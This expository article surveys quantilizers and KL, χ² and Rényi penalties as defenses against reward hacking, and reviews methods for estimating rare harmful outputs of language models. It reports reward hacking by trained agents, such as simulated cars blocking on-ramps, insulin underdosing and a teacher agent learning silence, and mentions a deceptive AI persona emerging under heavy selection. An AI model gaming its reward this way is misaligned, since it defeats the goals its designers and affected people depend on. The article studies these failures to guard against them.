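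| Video Pinball | In-game score | Game score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | 380 |

In the pinball game, the hidden cost is the penalty for the bumper trick. The theorem covers it because the penalty is never negative. In the other two tasks, the proxy and the true performance measure different things, and Carey treats the hidden reward as unlimited in both directions. According to the theory, only imitation has a guarantee in those tasks.

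The pinball demonstrations came from an existing dataset, while Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper runs in about four hours. (Their run counts in the paper, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735, so one of the paper's figures is off by 100.) To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. The results cover five training runs with different random seeds.

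The paper is inconsistent about q. Its description of the method gives values from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and the discussion of Hopper also refers to 0.01. The plotted values are probably the ones Carey used. If so, the strictest quantilizers had very little training data, since the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

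Quantilizers beat the maximizers on every task, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation. Milder quantilizers did not improve much on imitation. Imitation was one of the baselines, so the abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong.

In the human demonstrations for Hopper, runs with more forward lean also tended to have better true performance, so the top-ranked runs were good ones to copy. The proxy became misleading only when the maximizer leaned further forward than people did. No worst-case guarantee covered this task, so the result depended on the favorable relationship between proxy score and true performance.

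Video Pinball is a weak test of the theorem. A stricter q raised the proxy score in the other two tasks, as it should, but Carey found no clear trend in Video Pinball. Selection seems to have had little effect on what the networks learned, possibly because there were so few demonstrations. Carey also notes that the guarantee might not carry over to trained agents in general, because they learn from a sample of demonstrations without access to γ itself, and because the network only approximates the quantilizer's policy.

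*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports the closest later test, which used softened best-of-N rather than a quantilizer. The test covered 60 robot test cases with ten repetitions each, at four degrees of softness.

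## Other penalties and the adversaries they imply

Taylor's game turns a budget for hidden costs into a penalty on the largest density ratio, and a quantilizer is the best response to that penalty. Developers of language models usually apply a KL penalty instead, which also has a worst-case theorem, as do many other penalties. If such a theorem were enough to justify a penalty, all of these penalties would be justified, even though they lead to different policies.

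### The KL penalty as a game

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a policy π from γ is the policy's average log density ratio, E_π[log(π(a)/γ(a))]. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. An agent with a KL penalty maximizes

E_π[U] − (1/β) × KL(π‖γ)

where 1/β is the charge per nat. A high charge keeps the agent close to γ. The best policy multiplies each action's probability under γ by exp(βU(a)) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. It favors high-scoring actions but, unlike a quantilizer, never rules out anything that γ might do.

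Ortega and Lee (2014) used convex duality in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* to show that this agent acts as if it were playing against an adversary. The graph of a convex function curves upward, so the function's value at any point is the largest value that any of its tangent lines takes there. The KL divergence is a convex function of π's probabilities, and each of its tangents is the average under π of numbers assigned to the actions, minus a constant. The numbers act as hidden costs, and the highest tangent corresponds to the most damaging costs. The constant is the adversary's penalty for imposing them, which rises exponentially with their size.

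Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned this price into a limit. Their adversary lowers the reward of each action by Δr, which is the hidden cost c in the notation used so far. It may choose any costs that satisfy

**E_γ[exp(βc)] ≤ 1**

and the worst choice against a policy π is

c(a) = (1/β) × log(π(a)/γ(a))

This is easy to check. For any costs within the limit,

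β × E_π[c] − KL(π‖γ) = E_π[log(γ(a) × exp(βc(a))/π(a))] ≤ log E_γ[exp(βc)] ≤ 0

The middle step holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most KL/β. The worst choice of hidden cost reaches this bound. It also meets the limit exactly, because the average of π(a)/γ(a) under γ is 1.

The worst cost is positive for actions that the agent makes more likely and negative for actions that it makes less likely, so this adversary hides benefits as well as harms. Carey showed that only imitation has a guarantee when hidden benefits can offset harms without limit. Here the offset is limited because exp(βc) can't fall below zero. An action's hidden benefit, however large, makes room for harm elsewhere only up to that action's probability under γ.

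In the example with ten equally likely actions and scores from 1 to 10, the best KL-penalized policy at β = 0.5 picks the top action about 40% of the time and has an average score of 8.53. The adversary subtracts 2.75 from the top action's score and adds 6.25 to the bottom one's. All ten actions are then worth 7.25, which is the policy's guaranteed value in this game. Ortega and Lee proved that the adversary's best costs always make the agent indifferent among its actions. A quantilizer's adversary equalizes only the values of actions above the threshold.

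If Taylor's budget of k = 0.4 is the right assumption, the same KL-penalized policy guarantees 6.94 and the best quantilizer guarantees 7.67. The difference is small because γ has no rare actions in this example.

### What each penalty assumes about rare actions

Suppose γ takes some action once in a trillion times. A policy takes it 1% of the time and otherwise acts as γ would. The policy's KL divergence is

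0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.22 nats

A quantilizer with q = 0.8 has almost the same divergence, since log(1/0.8) is also about 0.22. If no hidden cost is negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1.25 times that of γ. But the other policy makes the rare action 10¹⁰ times as likely as γ does. If all the hidden cost comes from that action, the policy's expected cost is also 10¹⁰ times that of γ. So a designer who has a limit only on the average hidden cost can infer very little about hidden costs from a small KL divergence.

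The KL adversary cannot do this much damage. Every term in the average of exp(βc) is positive, so no single action can cost more than (1/β) × log(1/γ(a)). For the one-in-a-trillion action, this limit is 27.6/β. Using a KL penalty therefore assumes that the worst possible harm grows only with the logarithm of an action's rarity.

An assumption about correlation falls between the two. If the designers know how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward under γ, they know the standard deviation of the proxy's error relative to that of the true reward. The matching penalty is the square root of the χ² divergence. The χ² divergence is the average of (π(a)/γ(a) − 1)² under γ.

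| What the designer assumes under γ | Penalty | Where the adversary puts the cost | Highest cost of the rare action | Worst expected cost of the 1% policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative costs, average at most k | k × largest density ratio | All on the action with the largest ratio | 10¹² × k | 10¹⁰ × k |
| Errors average zero, with standard deviation s (from a known correlation) | s × √χ² | In proportion to the ratio minus 1 | 10⁶ × s | 10⁴ × s |
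| E_γ[exp(βc)] at most 1 | KL/β | In proportion to the log of the ratio | 27.6/β | 0.22/β |

The middle row is slightly simplified, because a known correlation also requires the error to be uncorrelated with the proxy.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that all three penalties are related to one family, the Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For the 1% policy, these are 0.22, 18.4 and 23.0. Higher orders give more weight to actions that γ seldom takes.

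### Heavy-tailed errors

For some kinds of error, no KL penalty, however large, gives a guarantee. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For these errors, the average of exp(βc) is infinite for every positive β, so the adversary's limit can't hold.

Their proof constructs a policy that exploits this by raising the total probability of all outcomes scoring above a high threshold t to d/t, for some fixed d. This adds at least about d to the expected score, however high t is. The KL divergence is roughly d/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those outcomes became more likely. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises. Such a policy can therefore achieve arbitrarily high expected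 proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

If true utility has light tails, such a policy ends up with about the same true utility as the base model, so the optimization does little good or harm. The enormous losses in the one-in-a-trillion example can occur only if true utility has a long tail on the bad side.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes true utility rise without limit. They doubt that the independence holds in practice. When they tested two open-source reward models on tens of thousands of sampled texts, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in reward. The search covered a tiny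 part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

Switching to a quantilizer doesn't make a heavy-tailed score useful. Kwa and colleagues also analyzed an agent that samples only from outcomes above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. When the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's true utility falls back to the average under γ as the threshold rises. The cap on the density ratio limits the harm but doesn't help the agent distinguish good actions from errors.

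Zhang and colleagues then studied penalties based on Rényi divergences of order greater than 1. They proved that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the expected proxy reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed distributions whose tails shrink like the exponential of a power of the score. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, higher orders reduced proxy score inflation and kept scores closer to a more trusted reward than KL did. The class excludes tails that shrink only as a power of the score. As a rough guide from the table, a χ² penalty requires a finite variance for those tails, and a cap on the density ratio requires only a finite average.

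### KL penalties in current training

Language-model training still uses KL penalties. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as a typical part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from a reward model fitted to people's judgments. The reference policy is often the model before RLHF.

Some recent methods move the reference model during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically resets it to the current policy, and *ARMOR* (2026) tests a penalty that uses the best model so far. This makes training more stable, but the penalty limits only how far the model moves from its latest reference. After many resets, the model may be far from the original, so the penalty no longer gives a guarantee relative to a base distribution that the designers thought safe. *ARMOR* also reports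 that a very strong penalty prevented improvement, and explains that a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little KL penalty if the reference already contains them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting the penalty to zero removes the base model from the objective.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed the χ² penalty after considering how people choose a proxy. Designers usually pick a score that tracks what they want when behavior is ordinary. Average speed, for example, is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated autonomous cars to maximize it, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

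Their definition requires the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation, r, over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations under that policy. Their theorem is then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

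The bound is positive only if the proxy gain exceeds the penalty, so it can show that a policy is safe but doesn't guarantee that a better one exists.

The theorem is demanding when applied to quantilizers. Suppose scores are normally distributed under γ and r = 0.8, a strong correlation. A quantilizer has a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1. With q = 0.5, its proxy gain is 0.80 standard deviations and the penalty is 0.6, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of about 0.25. With q = 0.1, the proxy gain rises to 1.75, but the penalty rises to 1.8, so the theorem no longer guarantees any true gain.

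In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the policy's occupancy measure, which is the distribution of situations and actions it visits over time. The usual KL penalty compares only the choices made in each situation. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step was a small change by that measure but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

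They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The occupancy columns cover situations and actions together.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
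| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as KL on choices | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, reward hacking occurs in all five environments, and training with a χ² penalty on occupancy beats the base policy in each. But the evidence that χ² works better than KL is weaker than the evidence that penalizing occupancy works better than penalizing choices. In insulin dosing, nearly all the improvement comes from using occupancy. In the chatbot task, χ² has an advantage of 0.13, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. In a further comparison that counted only the situations visited, KL did better than χ² on the pandemic task. Only the grid world shows a large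 advantage for χ². The comparison also reports each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward, and a designer who needs a proxy usually can't do that.

Liu and colleagues, whose adversary works within the same correlation limit, derived a lower bound from the exact solution of their game. In the same units, it is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

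Subtracting the squared proxy gain makes the bound tighter. The adversary controls only the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy, so it can't use the part of the policy's shift that follows the proxy.

They trained agents on this objective in the same five environments. By their measure, the worst-case true reward was better than under Laidlaw and colleagues' method, rising from about −19,600 to −268 in traffic control, from −27.5 to −1.7 in insulin dosing and from −1.84 to −0.10 for the chatbot. These figures exclude visits to situations that the reference policy never reaches, where the adversary has no limit.

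The reference policy scores exactly zero on this scale, whichever reward the adversary picks. By the maximin rule, imitating it would therefore have been better than using any of these trained agents. The agents did better on a narrower test in which the true reward had to be a weighted sum of features already in the proxy. An agent trained with that knowledge guaranteed gains of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When the test included features of the true reward that were missing from the proxy, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

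The extra caution also had a drawback, since the new general method earned less true reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in the traffic, chatbot and tomato tasks, though it earned more in the other two.

The results also depended heavily on r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in the traffic task, from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the agents trained with 0.3 and 0.4 earned more true reward than the reference policy. In each environment, they selected the r that gave the best worst-case return, and they acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing it. This procedure is hard to reconcile with a worst-case justification, because the correlation r is supposed to be a fact about the proxy, and assuming a higher r makes the adversary weaker for a policy with a positive proxy gain.

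### An adversary for every policy

Brekelmans and colleagues show that any policy that randomizes over its actions has a worst-case adversary under a KL penalty, even if the policy is not optimal. The same policy can have different adversaries, depending on the type and strength of the penalty. Ortega and Lee make the broader point that one can always construct an objective for which a given policy is optimal.

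Carey's result about imitation is an extreme case. Suppose a reckless planner books Alice the parachute nine times in ten and the ordinary train otherwise, and we know only that the average net hidden cost of its choices is at most k. Following the planner's policy then guarantees its average score minus k, while no other policy has any guaranteed value. The maximin rule therefore recommends the parachute nine times in ten, whatever the value of k.

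The mathematics is sound, but nobody has a reason to believe that the assumed limits on the adversary are all there is to know about the hidden costs. A worst-case theorem supports a policy only as far as independent evidence supports those limits. This applies to quantilizers as much as to the KL penalty.

The evidence needed to justify a penalty depends on which penalty is used. A ceiling on how bad any action can be would help justify a KL penalty. If errors lie within a range of width W, the bound from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* implies that a policy with a divergence of 0.22 nats adds at most about a third of W to the average error. Such a ceiling is easier to defend for a program that sorts photographs than for an agent that trades on the stock market. For the χ² penalty, Liu and colleagues suggest collecting true rewards for a sample of situations and estimating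 the correlation from them. But the sample will probably miss rare errors, and a few very large errors can change the correlation considerably.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze this problem for language models that learn from an automated judge. In a simplified version of their model, one output in a thousand is bad. The judge scores bad outputs +1 when they deserve −1, and correctly scores all others 0. Its mean squared error on the base model's outputs is only 0.004, so it looks accurate. But a model trained against it with a KL penalty and β = 10 produces bad outputs 96% of the time. The average of exp(βc), which should be at most 1, is about 485,000.

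Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts to label outputs sampled from a model already optimized against the judge. Their method gives extra weight to the outputs that this model seldom produces. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user), correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, while labels on the base model's outputs did not. The method's guarantee still assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's scores, an assumption that they say "typically cannot be verified".

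## What it takes for the base distribution to be safe

If no hidden cost is negative, the only other limit on a quantilizer's adversary is the cost budget, k. According to a LessWrong comment on *explained simply quantilizers*, a guarantee against such an adversary is useful when someone can easily specify "a knowably safe policy" but knows only that the costs are never negative. That person needs to know in what sense the policy is safe and how anyone could find that out.

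### Four meanings of "safe"

People who call a base distribution safe may mean that its typical actions are harmless, that its average cost is low, that it almost never produces a catastrophe, or that it stays safe in new situations. The theorem uses only the average cost in the situation where the agent has to choose.

Observing that typical actions are harmless is weak evidence that the average cost is low. Suppose one action in 10,000 costs a million units and the rest cost nothing. Someone who watches a few hundred actions will probably see no harm, yet the average cost is 100. If the costly action also scores in the top 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it 1% of the time, at an average cost of 10,000.

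MIRI's announcement of the quantilizer paper relies on catastrophes being improbable. In one of its examples, a system meant to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. A quantilizer will seldom do this if γ gives such plans a very low probability. That probability must be lower when q is smaller, since a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can turn a one-in-a-million plan into a one-in-10,000 plan. The probabilities of many plans can also add up. A million plans with a probability of one in a billion each have a total probability of one in a thousand, and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might choose only from these plans. Harm can also be high without any catastrophes. If 1% of γ's actions cause 500 units of harm and the rest cause none, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause 500 units every time.

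A low average cost limits the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe costs at least L, its probability under γ is at most k/L, because otherwise catastrophes alone would push the average cost above k. Under a quantilizer, the probability is at most k/(qL).

New situations are a problem because a low average cost over many situations can hide a high average in one of them. Suppose γ has no hidden costs in ordinary situations but costs 5,000 units on average in an unusual one that comes up once in a thousand decisions. The overall average is 5. But once the agent is in the unusual situation, the relevant average is 5,000, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cost up to 500,000 on average.

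### How many clean samples are enough

Suppose the designers draw n independent actions from γ and none of them ends in disaster. If the true disaster rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This is about 5% when pn = 3. At 95% confidence, n clean samples therefore support a disaster rate of at most about 3/n.

The cost bound also applies to disaster rates. If every disaster has a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 0, the average cost is the disaster rate, so a quantilizer's disaster rate is at most 1/q times γ's. The table shows how much evidence the designers need to certify that a quantilizer causes at most one disaster in a million actions.

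| q | Highest disaster rate allowed under γ | Clean samples of γ needed | Quantilizer actions to judge in a direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3 million |

A company whose staff answer 100,000 calls a day would need more than eight years of disaster-free calls to reach 300 million. If the record included one disaster, it would need to be about 470 million calls long.

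Testing the quantilizer directly requires as many draws from γ. The simplest way to run a quantilizer is to draw actions from γ and keep those that score above the cut-off. With q = 0.01, this discards 99 out of every 100, so 3 million quantilizer actions take about 300 million draws. But a computer can calculate the scores, so someone needs to judge the consequences of only the 3 million actions that remain.

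Testing the agent directly clearly takes less work when its actions can be judged by reading a text before anyone acts on it. But if someone has to carry out an action and wait for the results, the test exposes people to an agent whose safety is in doubt. The bound is mainly useful in these cases, provided that γ already has a long record. The company's staff, for example, have already answered their calls, so nobody has to release the agent to learn from them.

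A detailed record can make the bound unnecessary even then. If it lists every action with its outcome, the designers can check only the top-scoring 1%. These actions are a sample of what the quantilizer would do, assuming that its presence doesn't change how actions turn out. If none of these 3 million actions led to disaster, the limit is again one in a million, and disasters among lower-scoring actions no longer raise it. The bound is still useful when the record contains only totals, such as the number of accidents per year. It also holds for every U, so it is useful when the designers expect to change the score later.

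Setting k requires a limit on the cost of the worst possible disaster as well as on the disaster rate. If the worst disaster costs L, n clean samples limit the average cost of disasters under γ to about 3L/n. After 300 million clean samples, disasters that cost a billion units each could still add 10 units to γ's average cost and 1,000 to the quantilizer's. Without a known limit on L, no number of clean samples is enough to set k.

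Sampling also reveals only the costs that someone can recognize. If a judge notices half of all disasters, the designers need twice as many samples. If the judge never notices a certain kind of disaster, such as harm that takes twenty years to appear or harm hidden by unrelated benefits, more samples don't help. This is a serious limitation because designers use quantilizers to guard against costs they may have overlooked.

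### Human behavior as the base

Human behavior has the longest record of any candidate for γ. In *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post, Carey argues that good teachers demonstrate what their instructions omit, and that they should also remember the mistakes they often make when they write the score. This is reasonable for common mistakes, but it gives less assurance about rare ones, which a strict quantilizer can make common.

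Carey also lists what a task needs for the theorem to be a good model of it:

- A result only modestly better than a human's is good enough.
- Everything important is in either the score or the demonstrations.
- The agent does not reduce the frequency of very large benefits that nobody notices.
- Scores differ enough among actions to make selection worthwhile.

Carey considered it an open question whether any realistic and important task meets these conditions.

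The discussion below the post raises another problem, using the example of schools that judge teachers by their students' test scores. A school could choose at random among teachers above some performance threshold, which works best if "counterfeit performance" is limited. But teachers who know about the score may all teach to the test as hard as they can, and then nothing limits the hidden cost. Human behavior is therefore a better base distribution if the people who supplied it had little reason to care about the agent's score.

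Suppose the designers solve this problem and train a model to predict what one careful person would do. A very good model may leave almost nothing to select from. It might give the person's usual action a probability of 99.5% and divide the other 0.5% among all other actions. If the usual action scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it every time and gains nothing over imitation. If the alternatives all score higher, they make up half of the quantilizer's choices, and many of them may be actions that the person would never take and that the model included by mistake.

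One reply is that people could have acted differently for trivial reasons, because the plans they consider depend on what happens to come to mind. The designers could therefore predict a person's choice under many small changes, such as a different order of options or a slightly warmer room, and use the resulting spread of actions as γ. Most such changes are harmless, but some affect whether an action is sensible, as a warmer room does when the decision is whether to wear a jacket. The wider distribution also has a weaker track record, because the record only shows what people did in the actual circumstances, not the altered ones.

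The designers could instead build the base distribution from the actions of many people, whose choices do differ. But a large population includes careless and malicious people, and a strict quantilizer may select their actions if those actions score well.

### Learned imitators

An agent that learns γ from examples samples from an imitator, so the cost bound holds relative to the imitator and not to the people it copies. Suppose people cause disasters at a rate of p and the imitator misplaces a total probability of δ, so that no set of actions is more than δ likelier under the imitator than under the people. A quantilizer's disaster rate is then at most

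(p + δ)/q

Even if people never cause disasters, a designer who wants this limit to be one in a million with q = 0.01 needs δ to be at most one in 100 million. A million demonstrations are far too few to show that an imitator is that accurate.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why an imitator's errors can be dangerous. Training keeps the KL divergence of the people from the imitator small. This heavily penalizes the imitator for ruling out things that people do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. An agent can then take that action about as often as the imitator does, which keeps its divergence from the imitator close to zero but makes its divergence from the people infinite.

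Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator in new situations. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any such hypothesis and any event that has never happened, there is a modified hypothesis that predicts the same behavior until the event and near-perfect pursuit of the agent's score afterwards, so both fit the past equally well. If the modification makes the program Δ bits longer, the modified hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

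Once the event happens, an agent can follow this near-maximizing policy with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, however careful the demonstrators were. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving car development, where developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

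The theorem is less worrying for mild quantilizers than for agents with a large KL budget. The same construction limits the density ratio of the near-maximizing policy to about 2^Δ, so a quantilizer that chooses once among whole policies could follow that policy if q were as small as 2^(−Δ). But q = 0.01 gives the agent the equivalent of only 6.6 bits, since 2^6.6 is about 100, and a program that searches for high-scoring plans probably needs many more bits.

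Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the agent's base policy. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

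The agents learned to say nothing. Silence from the student counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5, and the teacher could encourage it by staying silent too. Starting this pattern used much of the KL budget, but continuing it used very little because Mixtral is likely to continue a simple pattern. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the unmodified model's better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

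A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They conclude that the imitator is much more likely than real people to produce this simple behavior. The experiment supports their claim that agents can exploit an imitator's bias toward simple behavior, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring policies are simple in general. It also allowed more selection than a quantilizer with q = 0.01, whose KL divergence is at most 4.6 nats.

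As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the hypotheses that still have substantial weight. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks a human what to do. If the true description of the demonstrators is among those hypotheses, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than the demonstrators are.

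This property would also restore the quantilizer's bound. If the agent takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the cautious imitator does, then it also takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the people do. In an unfamiliar situation, the cautious imitator's probabilities may add up to less than q, and the agent would have to ask for help with the remaining probability.

The probability that the imitator asks falls to zero over time, but someone has to be available to answer until then. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models trained together might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

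### Generative models as the base

A language model trained on human writing is the most readily available imitator. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers using one as γ. The designers would give the model a text in which a good person describes how they intend to do a task, sample several continuations and keep the one that scores best.

If sampled only once, such a system is about as safe as the person it describes and no more capable. Jermyn says it is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. It is still not entirely safe, because the model may imitate someone who only believes they are good.

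The designers can get better results by asking for an unusually capable person or by drawing more samples, but both make the system more dangerous. A very capable biologist might invent something useful that also makes engineered pandemics easier. With many draws, the best-scoring answer may come from a character who is unlikely to exist, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant human. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer has little advantage over its generative model, because any increase in power also increases the danger.

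A prompt can select as strongly as a quantilizer. If a prompt describes one person in a thousand and the model follows it exactly, an action can become up to a thousand times more likely than it is among people in general. Then applying a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that ratio to 100,000. A good safety record for ordinary people is therefore weak evidence about a base distribution of extremely capable people.

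Selection also takes a lot of computing power. Halving q adds one bit of selection and doubles the number of draws, so ten bits require about a thousand draws per answer. Jermyn suspects that the same computing power would be better used on a larger model trained for longer.

One commenter argues that quantilizers need only be safer than an agent that searches for high scores without a generative model, not safer than the generative model itself, and that they can be if the training distribution is safe and the task requires little filtering. The commenter considers an unsafe training distribution a bigger problem than the trade-off between power and safety, and suggests training a second model on the selected answers to avoid repeated sampling.

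Another reply proposes gradual improvement. The designers would ask for the work of a fairly good biologist and add the model's answers to its training data, so that the standard for fairly good work rises over time. Jermyn thinks this is better than asking for superhuman work directly but only slightly comforting, since a series of small steps could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system. The cost bound doesn't remove this worry, because if each round kept only the better half of the model's answers and trained on nothing else, ten rounds could make an answer 1,024 times likelier than at the start.

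### Rare behavior in language models

Language models are a practical test of how safe a learned base distribution can be, because people use them enough to produce very long records. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) says that people send language models billions of requests every day. At that rate, collecting 300 million samples takes less than a day. Obtaining a clean record and judging whether it is clean are much harder.

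Angell and colleagues gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. All five models had received safety training, and none of the requests used tricks to get around it. For each request, the table compares each model's single most predictable answer with 10,000 random ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
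|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models therefore look safe if only typical answers count. But a score that rewards helpfulness might rank a harmful answer above a refusal. If a model gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could give it once in 100. These requests are deliberately harmful, so the results do not measure average behavior in ordinary use.

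Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed to estimate rare behavior. They altered a model's internal activity so that it produced harmful answers more often, and weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

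The same proportional reduction would cut 300 million samples to between 15 and 30 million. The method still depends on an automated judge and can easily miss kinds of harm that the altered model rarely produces. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is little evidence about another.

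Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed even fewer trials, as few as 200, to estimate how often models consume excessive resources. Their method moves step by step toward prompts that cause more severe behavior and tracks how probable those prompts are. The estimate applies to an artificial distribution of prompts that a second language model helps to define. To use it for k, a designer would have to show that the agent will meet similar situations.

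Forecasting can also reduce the number of samples needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the pattern among the ten most dangerous queries to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

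This is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work, but it is far from a guarantee. A tenfold error in γ's disaster rate is as large as the increase the bound allows when q falls from 1 to 0.1. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for query sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set, whereas going from 1,000 queries to 300 million is a 300,000-fold increase. They also assumed that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution.

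*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts can fail when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack. As a partial answer, it proposes training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast from tests. This reportedly makes forecasts much more accurate with little or no loss of safety or performance. Designers who can choose their own γ could prefer a model with predictable failures, but they would still need tests that include the relevant kinds of input.

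The most realistic evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count misbehavior. After release, they applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

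If all 1.3 million conversations had been clean and had come from a single model, we could have inferred a misbehavior rate of at most 2.3 in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can multiply that rate by up to 100, to about one in 4,300. But the graders found many kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers' search for new kinds had a detection threshold of about 0.003% of conversations. A behavior just below that threshold could make up about 0.3% of this quantilizer's replies.

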